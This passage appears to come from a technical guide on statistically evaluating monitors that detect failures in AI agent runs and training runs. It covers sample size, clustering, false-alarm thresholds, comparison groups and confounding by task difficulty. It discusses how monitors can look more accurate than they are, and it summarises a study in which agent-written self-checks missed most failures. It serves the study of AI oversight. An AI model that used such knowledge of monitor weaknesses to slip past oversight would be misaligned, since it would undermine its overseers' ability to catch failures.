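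Medical statisticians have studied how many cases a validation study needs. *External validation of clinical prediction models* quotes earlier advice to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably more than 250 of each. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) also mention the minimum of 100 of each in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, and a minimum of 200 of each for checking whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies across their range. They treat these rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the setting. They recommend calculating the sample size from the expected performance and the widest acceptable confidence interval.

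The formula above gives the number of runs needed for a 95% interval for AUROC no wider than 0.10. With equal numbers of failing and healthy runs, a study needs about 79 of each if the true AUROC is 0.90, 151 if it is 0.80 and 208 if it is 0.70. The 100-and-100 rule would therefore give enough runs for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 but too few for one at 0.80 or 0.70. Since the true AUROC is unknown, the cautious choice is to plan for the lowest plausible value.

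### Failures that share a task or a cause

All the calculations so far assume that each failure is a separate piece of evidence. Runs of the same task often fail in the same way, so a monitor that catches one failure is likely to catch the rest. The same applies to repeated failures in one training run, such as the recurring loss spikes in the discarded stretches of K2-Horizon's training.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike two cases from the same group are than two cases from different groups. *ρ* is 0 when grouping makes no difference and 1 when all cases in a group have the same result. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

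*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much more a model's score can vary when test problems share templates. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, recording one model's score on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when all the problems came from different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Results on variants of the same template were strongly correlated (intraclass correlation 0.74), so extra variants added little information.

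Qiu found much weaker clustering on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The median correlation between tasks from the same code repository was 0.034. Even so, forty tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole set.

Now suppose a study of a failure monitor has 100 failures, 10 on each of 10 tasks.

| Correlation between detections on the same task | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent failures |
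|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.034 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 13 |

Qiu's correlations are for whether a model solves a problem. The correlation for whether a monitor detects a failure may differ, so an evaluator has to estimate it from several failures on each of many tasks.

Another way to allow for clustering is to resample whole groups. In a cluster bootstrap, the evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement, includes every failure from each drawn task, and calculates the detection rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the same recorded run appears several times in the data, it must also be resampled as a unit. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) did this in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, where they replayed the same robot runs in several orders.

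Failures can also be grouped in two ways at once. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs with built-in checks meant to report trouble. The programs ran unsupervised in altered environments, and the researchers counted how many of the resulting failures the checks missed. Each failure involves one program and one alteration, and a few alterations can cause most of the failures. In one set of results, five alterations caused 187 of 295 failures. Cao and colleagues therefore resampled programs and alterations together. The table compares their intervals with exact intervals that treat every failure as independent.

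| Environment | Failures | Programs | Missed by the checks | Interval assuming independence | Interval resampling programs and alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 201 | 36 | 63% | 56% to 70% | 40% to 83% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 26 | 7 | 50% | 30% to 70% | 8% to 100% |
| Scaling a web service | 107 | 18 | 64% | 54% to 73% | 44% to 83% |
| AppWorld (simulated everyday apps) | 415 | 55 | 84% | 80% to 87% | 73% to 93% |

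Under the independence assumption, three of the four results would show that the checks miss more than half of all failures, but with proper resampling only the AppWorld result shows this.

A cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. When all the failures come from one or two sources, the data contain almost no information about how results vary between sources. Qiu instead estimates the correlation within groups from other data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for a simple success rate, but coverage was as low as 76% for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

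### How many successful runs a threshold needs

How many runs are needed to choose an alarm threshold is a separate question. Both common methods use only successful runs, which are usually easier to collect than failures. An operator might, for example, accept false alarms on 10% of successful runs.

Split conformal calibration works as follows:

1. Run the finished monitor on *n* successful runs that played no part in building it, and record the highest score in each run.
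2. Sort these peak scores from lowest to highest. Multiply *n* + 1 by 0.9 and round up to get a position *k*.
3. Use the score in position *k* as the threshold, and raise an alarm only when a new run exceeds it.

If a new successful run comes from the same population, its peak score is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 places among the calibration scores. The chance that it lands above position *k* is therefore at most 10%. With nine calibration runs, *k* is 9 and the threshold is the highest score. With eight, *k* is still 9, but there is no ninth score, and using the highest score as the threshold would only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most one in nine, or 11%. For their real robot data, Jadhav and colleagues had only five calibration runs in each sequence, so they set the target at 50% and reported no false-alarm rate for those runs.

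The 10% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, so the threshold from any one set can have a much higher false-alarm rate. With nine runs, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%, and a 13% chance that it exceeds 20%.

An operator who wants confidence in the particular threshold can use an exact binomial test instead. Kumar and colleagues used a version called Learn-then-Test:

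1. List candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the calibration runs.
2. Count the false alarms at the strictest threshold. Calculate how likely such a low count would be if the true false-alarm rate were 10%. If the probability is below 5%, accept the threshold.
3. Repeat with the next threshold, stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one accepted.

Testing many thresholds this way does not increase the chance of error. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it first accepts the strictest bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

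Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 10% takes at least 29 successful runs, even if there are no false alarms. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 5.2% in 28 runs (0.9²⁸) and 4.7% in 29 (0.9²⁹). The test needs 46 runs if there is one false alarm and 61 if there are two. With no false alarms, a target of 5% requires 59 runs and a target of 20% requires 14.

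The added confidence makes the monitor less sensitive. For a 10% target and 290 successful runs, the test allows at most 20 false alarms rather than 29, which is 10% of the runs. Kumar and colleagues' threshold flagged 6.6% of their 290 successful runs, and one that allowed more false alarms would have caught more failures. They repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the data, setting aside some successful runs each time. The false-alarm rate on those runs exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, close to the intended 5%.

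Neither method shows how many failures the monitor will catch. Both also require the calibration runs to be independent and to resemble future runs, so 29 runs of a single task are not enough.

### Why small published studies overstate accuracy

Suppose ten research groups each build a monitor with a true detection rate of 60%, and each tests its monitor on 10 failures. Each group has a 16.7% chance of detecting at least 8 failures, so the chance that at least one of the ten groups does is 1 − (1 − 0.167)¹⁰, or 84%. If only groups that detect 8 or more publish, the published detection rates will average 83%. Readers would then overestimate these monitors by 23 percentage points, even if every group labelled its runs correctly and reported its result honestly.

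With 100 failures per group, the chance that any of the ten reaches 80% is about 1 in 6,000. Selecting by results is therefore most harmful when studies are small. Riley and colleagues note that reviews of clinical prediction models have found many validation studies too small, and they warn that this can lead to misleading claims.

A confidence interval does not correct for this selection. The exact interval for 8 of 10 runs from 44% to 97%, which includes the true 60%, but a reader who sees only successful studies will find the true rate near the bottom of most of the intervals. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior has the same problem. The most direct remedy is to test the same monitor on new failures, where the expected result is 60%. A drop from 80% to 60% would then reflect the luck of the first test, though readers may think the monitor has got worse.

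### What a pilot study can still do

A pilot with 10 failures can show that a monitor's alarms are associated with failure. Suppose a monitor flags 10 runs out of a set of 10 failing and 10 healthy ones, and 9 of the flagged runs are failing. If the alarms had fallen at random, 9 or more would have landed on failing runs about once in 1,800 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result would not show what the monitor responds to, which could be the difficulty of the task.

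A pilot can also end a project early. If a monitor catches only 2 of 10 failures, the exact 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 3% to 56%, so a team that needs 80% can stop there. Reading the ten transcripts is a quick way to find mistakes in the labels. If a labelling fault affects one in five failed runs, there is an 89% chance that it will appear at least once in a sample of ten.

A pilot can also help plan the main study, because its rough failure rate determines how many runs are needed. If 5% of runs fail, collecting 100 failures takes about 2,000 runs. A pilot that covers enough tasks can also provide a first estimate of how strongly results cluster. In Qiu's tests on the mathematics problems, pilots with 15 source questions predicted the effect of clustering to within about 16% in most trials. With six questions, the error ranged from −38% to +20%. Results from earlier systems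 on the same benchmark can serve as a pilot without any new runs. On SWE-bench Verified, three previous submissions were enough to predict the effect of clustering for a typical new submission.

Riley and colleagues allow researchers to include pilot data in the final sample. This is reasonable if the monitor was finished before the pilot. If the team used the pilot to choose the monitor's inputs or threshold, the main study has to exclude those ten failures from its count.

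## Choosing the runs to compare failures with

If the pilot study had no healthy runs, the detection rate would still be 90%, but the false-alarm rate would be undefined because there would be no healthy runs to divide by. A monitor that raises an alarm on every run would detect 100% of the failures in such a study, and nobody could tell from the data that it is useless.

Alarms raised early in failed runs, before the agent went wrong, give a false-alarm rate for runs that later failed. That rate may not hold for successful runs, because the two groups may have differed from the first step. For instance, the failed runs may have started from vaguer bug reports.

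Comparing failures with too narrow a range of healthy cases can be almost as unhelpful as having no healthy cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of OCTA and OCT for myopic choroidal neovascularisation* reviewed five studies of eye scans for abnormal blood vessels in short-sighted patients. For one type of scan, the reviewers could not calculate a pooled false-positive rate because the studies' control groups were too narrow to give stable estimates. Only two of the five studies recruited patients consecutively, as they arrived.

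### The prosecutor's fallacy

Without a comparison group, an evaluator can easily mistake the chance of an alarm given a failure for the chance of a failure given an alarm. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, a term that Thompson and Schumann introduced in 1987, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025). Suppose a thief's description fits one man in 50,000, and the police in a city of a million men arrest someone who fits it. About 20 men in the city fit the description, so on this evidence alone the chance that the police have the thief is about 5%. A prosecutor would commit the fallacy by arguing that the man is almost certainly guilty because an innocent man had only a 1 in 50,000 chance of fitting the description.

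Ecologists faced the same problem when they looked for signs that a lake, a reef or an animal population was about to collapse. In theory, a system that is losing stability recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances (critical slowing down). Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation), and the fluctuations grow (higher variance). Researchers often tested these signals on historical records of systems that had collapsed.

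In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated the effect of this selection. Their populations had two stable states, one thriving and one collapsed, and conditions never changed, so no population was losing stability. Occasionally, chance fluctuations pushed a population below the size from which it could recover. In 266 populations that collapsed this way, they measured variance and autocorrelation in a window sliding along each record. They then measured how consistently each quantity rose, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall.

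Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in the collapsed populations than in the simulated populations as a whole. Someone with only the 266 records could have concluded that the signals had warned of a loss of stability that never took place. Boettiger and Hastings recommended replicated experiments, in which researchers also observe the systems that don't collapse.

The pattern arises because a population that reaches the threshold by chance must have taken many steps in the same direction. Such a path has high autocorrelation, and it has higher variance because it moves further from the average than usual.

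Given this result, the ecologist John Drake suggested that rising variance and autocorrelation might forecast chance collapses, since they tend to precede them. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied by repeating the analysis on a process that cannot collapse because it has only one stable state. They selected the stretches leading up to an unusually large deviation, about 3.6 standard deviations from the resting value. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise there too. The signals accompany any large excursion, including those that end with a return to normal. Chance excursions are also fast, so any warning would be short.

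Some sudden changes do have detectable precursors. *Precursors to Rare Events in Stochastic Resonance* (2019) identifies an early-warning indicator for chance jumps in systems that also receive a periodic push. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial crashes, distinguishes several ways noise can cause a sudden change. A single large shock gives no warning, and strong but constant noise gave no consistent warning in the study's simulations. Slowly growing noise can also cause a sudden change, and a monitor could at least measure that growth. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the standard warning signals but never undergo a sudden transition.

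For AI monitors, this exchange suggests that if training loss drifts upward before it diverges, the most useful healthy runs for comparison are those whose loss drifted upward and then recovered.

### When no comparison runs exist

A developer with a single months-long training run may have no others to compare it with. Ecologists often have the same problem because they have only one lake to study. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) proposed simulating the missing comparison group. They fitted two models to the record, one of a stable system and one of a system slowly losing stability, and generated 500 artificial records from each. The share of records from the stable model that trigger the signal estimates the false-alarm rate, and the share from the other model estimates the detection rate.

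Testing whether the rise in variance or autocorrelation is statistically significant is a common but unreliable shortcut. The standard test for Kendall's τ assumes independent observations, but successive positions of a sliding window share most of their data. With enough measurements, the trend will be significant whether or not there is a warning.

A simulated comparison group is only as realistic as the model used to simulate it. It would not include a faulty processor or a bad batch of data unless someone added one to the simulation, and such events are likely to cause many of the false alarms in real runs.

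### Ten honey-bee colonies

A small field study shows how much a real comparison group can change the conclusion. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites had infested five colonies, which eventually collapsed. Beekeepers had treated the other five, which survived.

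Variance and autocorrelation often increased over time in the collapsing colonies, as the theory predicts, but they often increased in the surviving colonies too. The AUROC for variance was 0.32 with daily average temperatures and 0.53 with the 20-minute readings. For autocorrelation, it was 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in mean temperature had the highest AUROCs, at 0.57 and 0.66. With only five colonies of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.66 is about 0.18, so even this result could be due to chance.

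The temperature record of every collapsing hive also contained a distinct change point, at a median date of 12 October. All five surviving hives had one too, at a median date of 14 October, which suggests that much of the change was seasonal. Without the surviving hives for comparison, the change would have looked like the onset of collapse.

The researchers also tried an alert rule based on a persistent fall in mean temperature, and chose its limit from the same data. With the 20-minute readings, the rule eventually raised an alert in all five collapsing colonies and all five survivors. With daily averages, it flagged three of the collapsing colonies and all five survivors. If the researchers had studied only the collapsing colonies, they would have reported a 100% detection rate for the rule with 20-minute readings.

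The sample is too small to rule out a useful signal. Simulations by Proverbio and colleagues suggest that a signal may exist but take too long to appear. In their model of a colony, variance and autocorrelation gave a statistically significant warning only after about 1,600 days of data. One-year records gave no lasting signal at any sampling rate.

### Four comparison groups

An evaluator who can collect healthy runs must still choose which to use, because a false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of run it was measured on.

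| Comparison group | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean normal runs | How often does the monitor raise an alarm when nothing unusual happens? | Leaves out the healthy runs most likely to cause false alarms |
| Random sample of all runs | How often will an operator get a false alarm in practice? | Contains few unusual runs unless the sample is large |
| Matched runs | Does the monitor detect anything beyond the matched features? | Hides the value of those features |
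| Disturbed runs that still succeed | Can the monitor tell a failure from a harmless disturbance? | Overstates false alarms where disturbances are rare |

Clean runs are the easiest to collect, and they are enough to check whether a monitor raises too many false alarms to be used at all. A random sample gives the false-alarm rate that operators will see, if future runs resemble past ones. The evaluator draws this sample from all runs before knowing how they ended, then sets the failures aside. Leaving out runs that timed out, crashed and restarted, or needed a second attempt would turn it into a sample of clean runs.

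In a matched comparison, the evaluator pairs each failure with a healthy run that shares features such as the model, settings or stage of training. Zhao and colleagues matched their 200 healthy training runs to the failing ones. Comparing agents only within the same task is another form of matching. A difference that remains after matching cannot come from the matched features.

But those features may help predict failure. Suppose an agent depends on a web service that returns errors in 100 of 1,000 runs. Forty of those 100 runs fail, as do 45 of the other 900. A monitor that flags every run with a service error would catch 40 of the 85 failures (47%) and raise false alarms on 60 of the 915 healthy runs (7%). Its precision would be 40%, nearly five times the overall failure rate of 8.5%.

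Suppose the evaluator instead matches each failure with a healthy run that had the same service status. Forty of the 85 control runs then contain service errors, so the false-alarm rate is also 47% and the monitor looks worthless. The matched test correctly shows that the monitor detects nothing beyond service errors, but an operator who saw only that test would discard a useful alarm.

Matching does more harm when the matched feature is an early symptom of the failure. If a confused agent starts repeating commands, pairing runs by their number of repeated commands removes the sign that a good monitor would use. Evaluators should therefore match on features that were fixed before the run began, and also report the unmatched result.

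### Harmless changes that look like failures

Cao and colleagues' study of self-improving agents includes both unchanged runs and disturbed runs that still succeed, so it shows how much these two groups can differ. Before a program runs unsupervised, the agent that wrote it tests it, studies its mistakes and revises it, keeping a new version only if it performs better. The researchers then freeze the program and change its environment.

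The study used five task domains: the arcade games Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, and Kangaroo; Craftax, an open-ended survival game; service autoscaling, in which a program adds and removes servers to meet hourly targets; and AppWorld, in which a program compiles a daily report. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote most of the programs, and the study repeated some parts with agents built on six other models.

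A change might alter what an action does, how heavy the workload is or what a response from an app means. The researchers kept a change only if the task could still be done. They ran each program under each change for ten episodes (a game or a simulated day) and counted the result as a failure if the program's average score fell below half its original average. They fixed these labels before comparing any detectors. Setting the limit at 30% or 70% of the original score made little difference.

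They compared four kinds of detector:

- The program's own checks are tests that the agent wrote into it during development, such as whether reaching a diver adds one to the number on board.
- The general monitor learns the normal range of many simple statistics from 20 ordinary episodes and raises an alarm when an episode leaves those ranges.
- The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program's count of successes, such as rescues, falls below half its normal average.
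- The monitor on request is one that the agent writes after development, when the researchers ask for it.

A detector counted as catching a failure if it raised an alarm in at least five of the ten episodes. The table gives the results for Codex's programs.

| Domain | Failures missed by the program's own checks | Failures missed by the general monitor | General monitor's alarms on unchanged episodes | General monitor's alarms on changed cases that still work |
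|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 5% | 3% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 55% | 18% | 2% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 64% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 89% | 61% | 14% | 40% |
| Craftax | 0% | 0% | 68% | 100% |

In the first three domains, the general monitor mostly detected change, whether or not the change did harm. It caught at least 82% of the failures, but it also raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the changed cases in which the program still worked. It raised false alarms on at most 3% of unchanged episodes, so a test that used only those episodes as controls would make it look excellent.

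In the last two columns, an unchanged episode counts if it has any alarm, while a changed case counts only if at least half of its ten episodes have one. Applying the stricter rule to the unchanged episodes would probably widen the gap.

The general monitor's false-alarm rate in practice would depend on how often harmless changes occur. Assuming the two Seaquest rates are comparable, the overall rate would be about 10% if one healthy case in ten involved a change (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 69%), and 36% if half did.

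Seaquest has enough cases to compare all four detectors. Precision here is the share of the alarms on changed cases that were failures.

| Detector (Seaquest) | Failures caught | Alarms on unchanged episodes | Alarms on changed cases that still work | Precision among changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General monitor | 97% | 3% | 73% | 36% |
| Program's own checks | 48% | 21% | 23% | 51% |
| Monitor on request | 75% | 1% | 8% | 80% |
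| Outcome rule | 93% | 5% | 11% | 82% |

The general monitor's figures differ slightly from those in the previous table because they also include programs without checks of their own. Of the 1,000 changed cases across all Seaquest programs, 295 (about 30%) were failures. Among the cases where the general monitor raised an alarm, the failure rate was only 36%. The outcome rule did much better, but it measures nearly the same thing as the failure label, so it detects a loss of performance rather than predicting one. It also cannot work in AppWorld, where the program cannot check whether its report is correct.

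The programs' own checks missed many failures because they did not test what had gone wrong. When one change made divers swim away from the submarine, rescues fell to zero. The check on picking up divers raised no alarm because it ran only when the submarine reached one. The researchers called Codex back after such unreported failures in three domains, without telling it what had changed, and it repaired 161 of 169.

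Cao and colleagues then told new Codex agents that a failed check was the only thing that would call them back. In Seaquest, the share of failures that the checks missed fell from 69% to 6%. The checks raised alarms on 12% of changed cases that still worked, up from 11%, so greater sensitivity to change does not alone explain the drop in misses. They also raised alarms on 10% of unchanged episodes, up from 6%. In AppWorld, the share of failures missed fell from 95% to zero, but programs written by three open models given the same instruction still missed 84% to 100% of their failures.

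The choice of test failures also affected the results. The researchers wrote nine of the Seaquest changes, and separate AI sessions that saw neither the programs nor their results wrote the other 16. The programs' own checks missed 39% of 57 failures under the researchers' changes and 59% of 111 under the AI sessions' changes. For new programs, the checks missed 38% and 69%, a similar difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures, but an evaluation based only on the researchers' changes would have made the checks look better.

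The normal episodes used to build a monitor also need to be varied. The general monitor raised alarms on 10% of unchanged episodes in Seaquest and 18% in service autoscaling when its reference was ten similar episodes. Those rates were 6% and 1% when the ten episodes covered the normal range of outcomes.

### Extreme cases in medical studies

In a case-control study, researchers select a group with a disease and a group without it, then give both the test. Evaluators of AI monitors do the same when they collect known failures and add healthy runs. This design saves much work when failures are rare. However, if the patients are severely ill and the controls are in perfect health, the study leaves out the borderline cases for which doctors need the test.

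Medical researchers have measured the resulting bias with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive test among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. In the pilot study, the odds of an alarm were 9 to 1 for failed runs and 1 to 9 for healthy ones, so the ratio is 81. Dividing the ratio for studies with a design flaw by the ratio for studies without it gives the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is above 1 when the flawed studies report higher accuracy.

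In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues analysed 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Studies that used a separate control group had a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the pilot's design inflated its ratio by the same factor, the real value would be 27. That corresponds, for example, to a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, instead of 90% and 10%.

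In 2006, Rutjes and colleagues published an analysis of 487 studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had an odds ratio 4.9 times as high, but only five studies had this design, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 37. The analysis measured two smaller effects more precisely. The odds ratio was about 1.5 times as high when researchers had not enrolled patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high when they had collected the data retrospectively. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that the odds ratio can also miss a bias that raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) later found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect measured accuracy.

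The inflation does not appear in every field. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of AI systems that detect a bone disease of the hip, found the opposite. The pooled detection rate was 89% and the false-positive rate was 7% in eight studies with healthy controls, compared with 95% and 4% in four studies whose controls had other diseases. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that leaving out four studies with separate control groups made no material difference. Both reviews compare small sets of studies that may differ in other ways, so they are weak evidence that the choice of controls is harmless, but they do show that dividing a published odds ratio by three is not a reliable correction.

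Choosing the healthy runs at random is safer and keeps the efficiency of a case-control study. If 200 of an operator's 20,000 runs fail, the evaluator can use all 200 failures and a random 400 of the 19,800 healthy runs. The detection and false-alarm rates then apply to the whole collection, apart from sampling error. The precision does not, because one run in three is a failure in the sample, compared with one in 100 in the whole collection. To correct the precision, the evaluator counts each sampled healthy run as 49.5 runs (19,800 ÷ 400).

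### Precision when failures are rare

The pilot study's 90% precision came from a sample in which half the runs had failed. Suppose the monitor keeps its 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate, but only 1% of runs fail. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 fail and the monitor flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy runs. Only 9 of its 108 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%.

In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate per run and *π* the prevalence of failures, then

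precision = *dπ* / [*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

| Runs that fail | Precision | Healthy runs flagged for each failure caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 5% | 32% | 2 |
| 1% | 8% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 111 |

Benchmarks can therefore overstate a monitor's precision, because agents fail often on them. At the 34% failure rate of Huang and colleagues' τ²-Bench runs, the pilot's monitor would have a precision of 82%. In a service where 1% of runs fail, about eleven in twelve of its warnings would be false.

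The likelihood ratio, *d*/*f*, does not depend on prevalence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* recommends it for evidence in court. For the pilot, the ratio is 90% ÷ 10% = 9, so an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by nine. If 1% of runs fail, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 11, which is again a probability of about 8%.

The likelihood ratio still depends on the comparison group. In Seaquest, the general monitor's ratio is about 32 if the healthy cases are unchanged episodes (97% ÷ 3%) and 1.3 if they are changed cases in which the program still works (97% ÷ 73%).

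The pilot's small sample adds further uncertainty. The 95% interval for the monitor's false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, so precision at 1% prevalence could be anything from 2% to about 75%, even if the 90% detection rate were exact. For half of its alarms to be correct at that prevalence, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. Showing a rate that low would require about 330 randomly chosen healthy runs without a false alarm.

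## Separating a failing run from a hard task or a long run

Healthy runs often come from easier tasks than failed runs do. A monitor that only detects task difficulty will therefore score most failed runs higher than healthy ones, even if it can't tell whether a particular run is going badly. Run length causes a similar problem, because agents tend to take more steps on tasks they fail.

### Two tasks and a hundred pairs

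Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two bug reports from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each one ten times and succeeded nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that never looks at a run could give each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs, each pairing a failure with a success.

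| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Which run gets the higher risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | The failed run |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | The successful run |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |

The pooled AUROC, which uses all 100 pairs, is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90. The invented pilot study had the same counts of 81, 1 and 18, and therefore the same AUROC. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in which both runs attempted the same task. All 18 are ties, so it is 0.50. An operator watching an attempt at the hard task would see a risk of 0.9 even if it was the one attempt that was going to succeed.

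The general relation needs one more term. A unit is one model working on one task. If unit *u* has *P*ᵤ failed and *N*ᵤ successful runs, then

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × cross-unit AUROC

*w* = Σ*P*ᵤ*N*ᵤ / (Σ*P*ᵤ × Σ*N*ᵤ)

The weight *w* is the share of pairs whose two members come from the same unit. In the Django example, *w* is 18/100 and the cross-unit AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988.

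The weight *w* shrinks quickly as tasks are added. If every task had the same number of runs and the same failure rate, *w* would be one divided by the number of tasks. Differences in difficulty make it smaller. In one of the study's data sets, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, *w* is 0.00068. Raising the within-task AUROC in that data set from 0.5 to 1 would add 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC if the cross-task part stayed the same.

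A monitor with real information about each run would also do well on cross-unit pairs, so a high pooled AUROC cannot show whether the monitor has that information. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) had already derived the same decomposition for language models solving mathematics problems, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues build on that work. Bulut notes that with one attempt per problem, *w* is zero and the within-task part cannot be measured.

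Holding the task fixed is not enough if the data mix several models, because a monitor can also improve its score by identifying the weaker models. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, combined the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. They scored each attempt by the agent's estimated ability minus the task's estimated difficulty. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715. When they gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark, the AUROC rose to 0.806, even though all tasks within a benchmark still had the same difficulty.

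### Predictors that never see the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections in which the same model attempted the same task repeatedly.

| Data set | Runs | Tasks | Models | Units with both outcomes | Pairs from the same unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 926 | 1 in 4,000 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 1,741 | 1 in 29,000 |
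| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks in ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 500 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 377 | 1 in 1,500 for one model, Laguna-XS.2 |

One difficulty predictor scores each run by how often the same model's other runs on that task failed. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent data and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, at or above the top of the range reported for published failure monitors.

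Leaving the run being scored out of its task's average failure rate keeps its outcome from leaking into the prediction, but would distort comparisons between runs of the same task. If five of ten attempts fail, a failed run has four failures among the other nine and a successful run has five. The successful run would always get the higher risk score, giving a within-task AUROC of zero. For that measure, the researchers used the plain task average, which gives every run of a task the same score and so an AUROC of 0.5.

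Task difficulty alone can produce a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but this does not prove that any given monitor got its score that way. The predictor that scored 0.945 also cannot be used on a task with no history. A predictor using only the issue text and repository name scored 0.598 on the SWE-agent data and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, however, a predictor using only the difficulty tier and subject area assigned by the benchmark's makers scored 0.826. Predictors using the early part of the run scored 0.732 to 0.752 there, and 0.498 to 0.542 within task. A study that reported only pooled AUROC would therefore have ranked them below the predictor based on difficulty tier and subject area.

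The next table gives the results for a predictor that used message lengths, error messages, repetition, wording and other features from the first few turns of each SWE-agent run.

| Information used (SWE-agent data) | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
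| Difficulty predictor, no turns | 0.945 | 0.500 |

After five turns, the monitor looks modestly useful by the pooled figure but barely better than chance by the within-task figure. The signal grows with time. Short runs dropping out of the sample could explain part of that growth, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On SWE-rebench, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through twenty turns.

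The agent's capability may explain some of this difference. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failures were harder to predict for more capable models (rank correlation −0.66). The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, but a monitor tested on a weak agent may well do worse on a stronger successor to that agent.

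### Published monitors and activation probes

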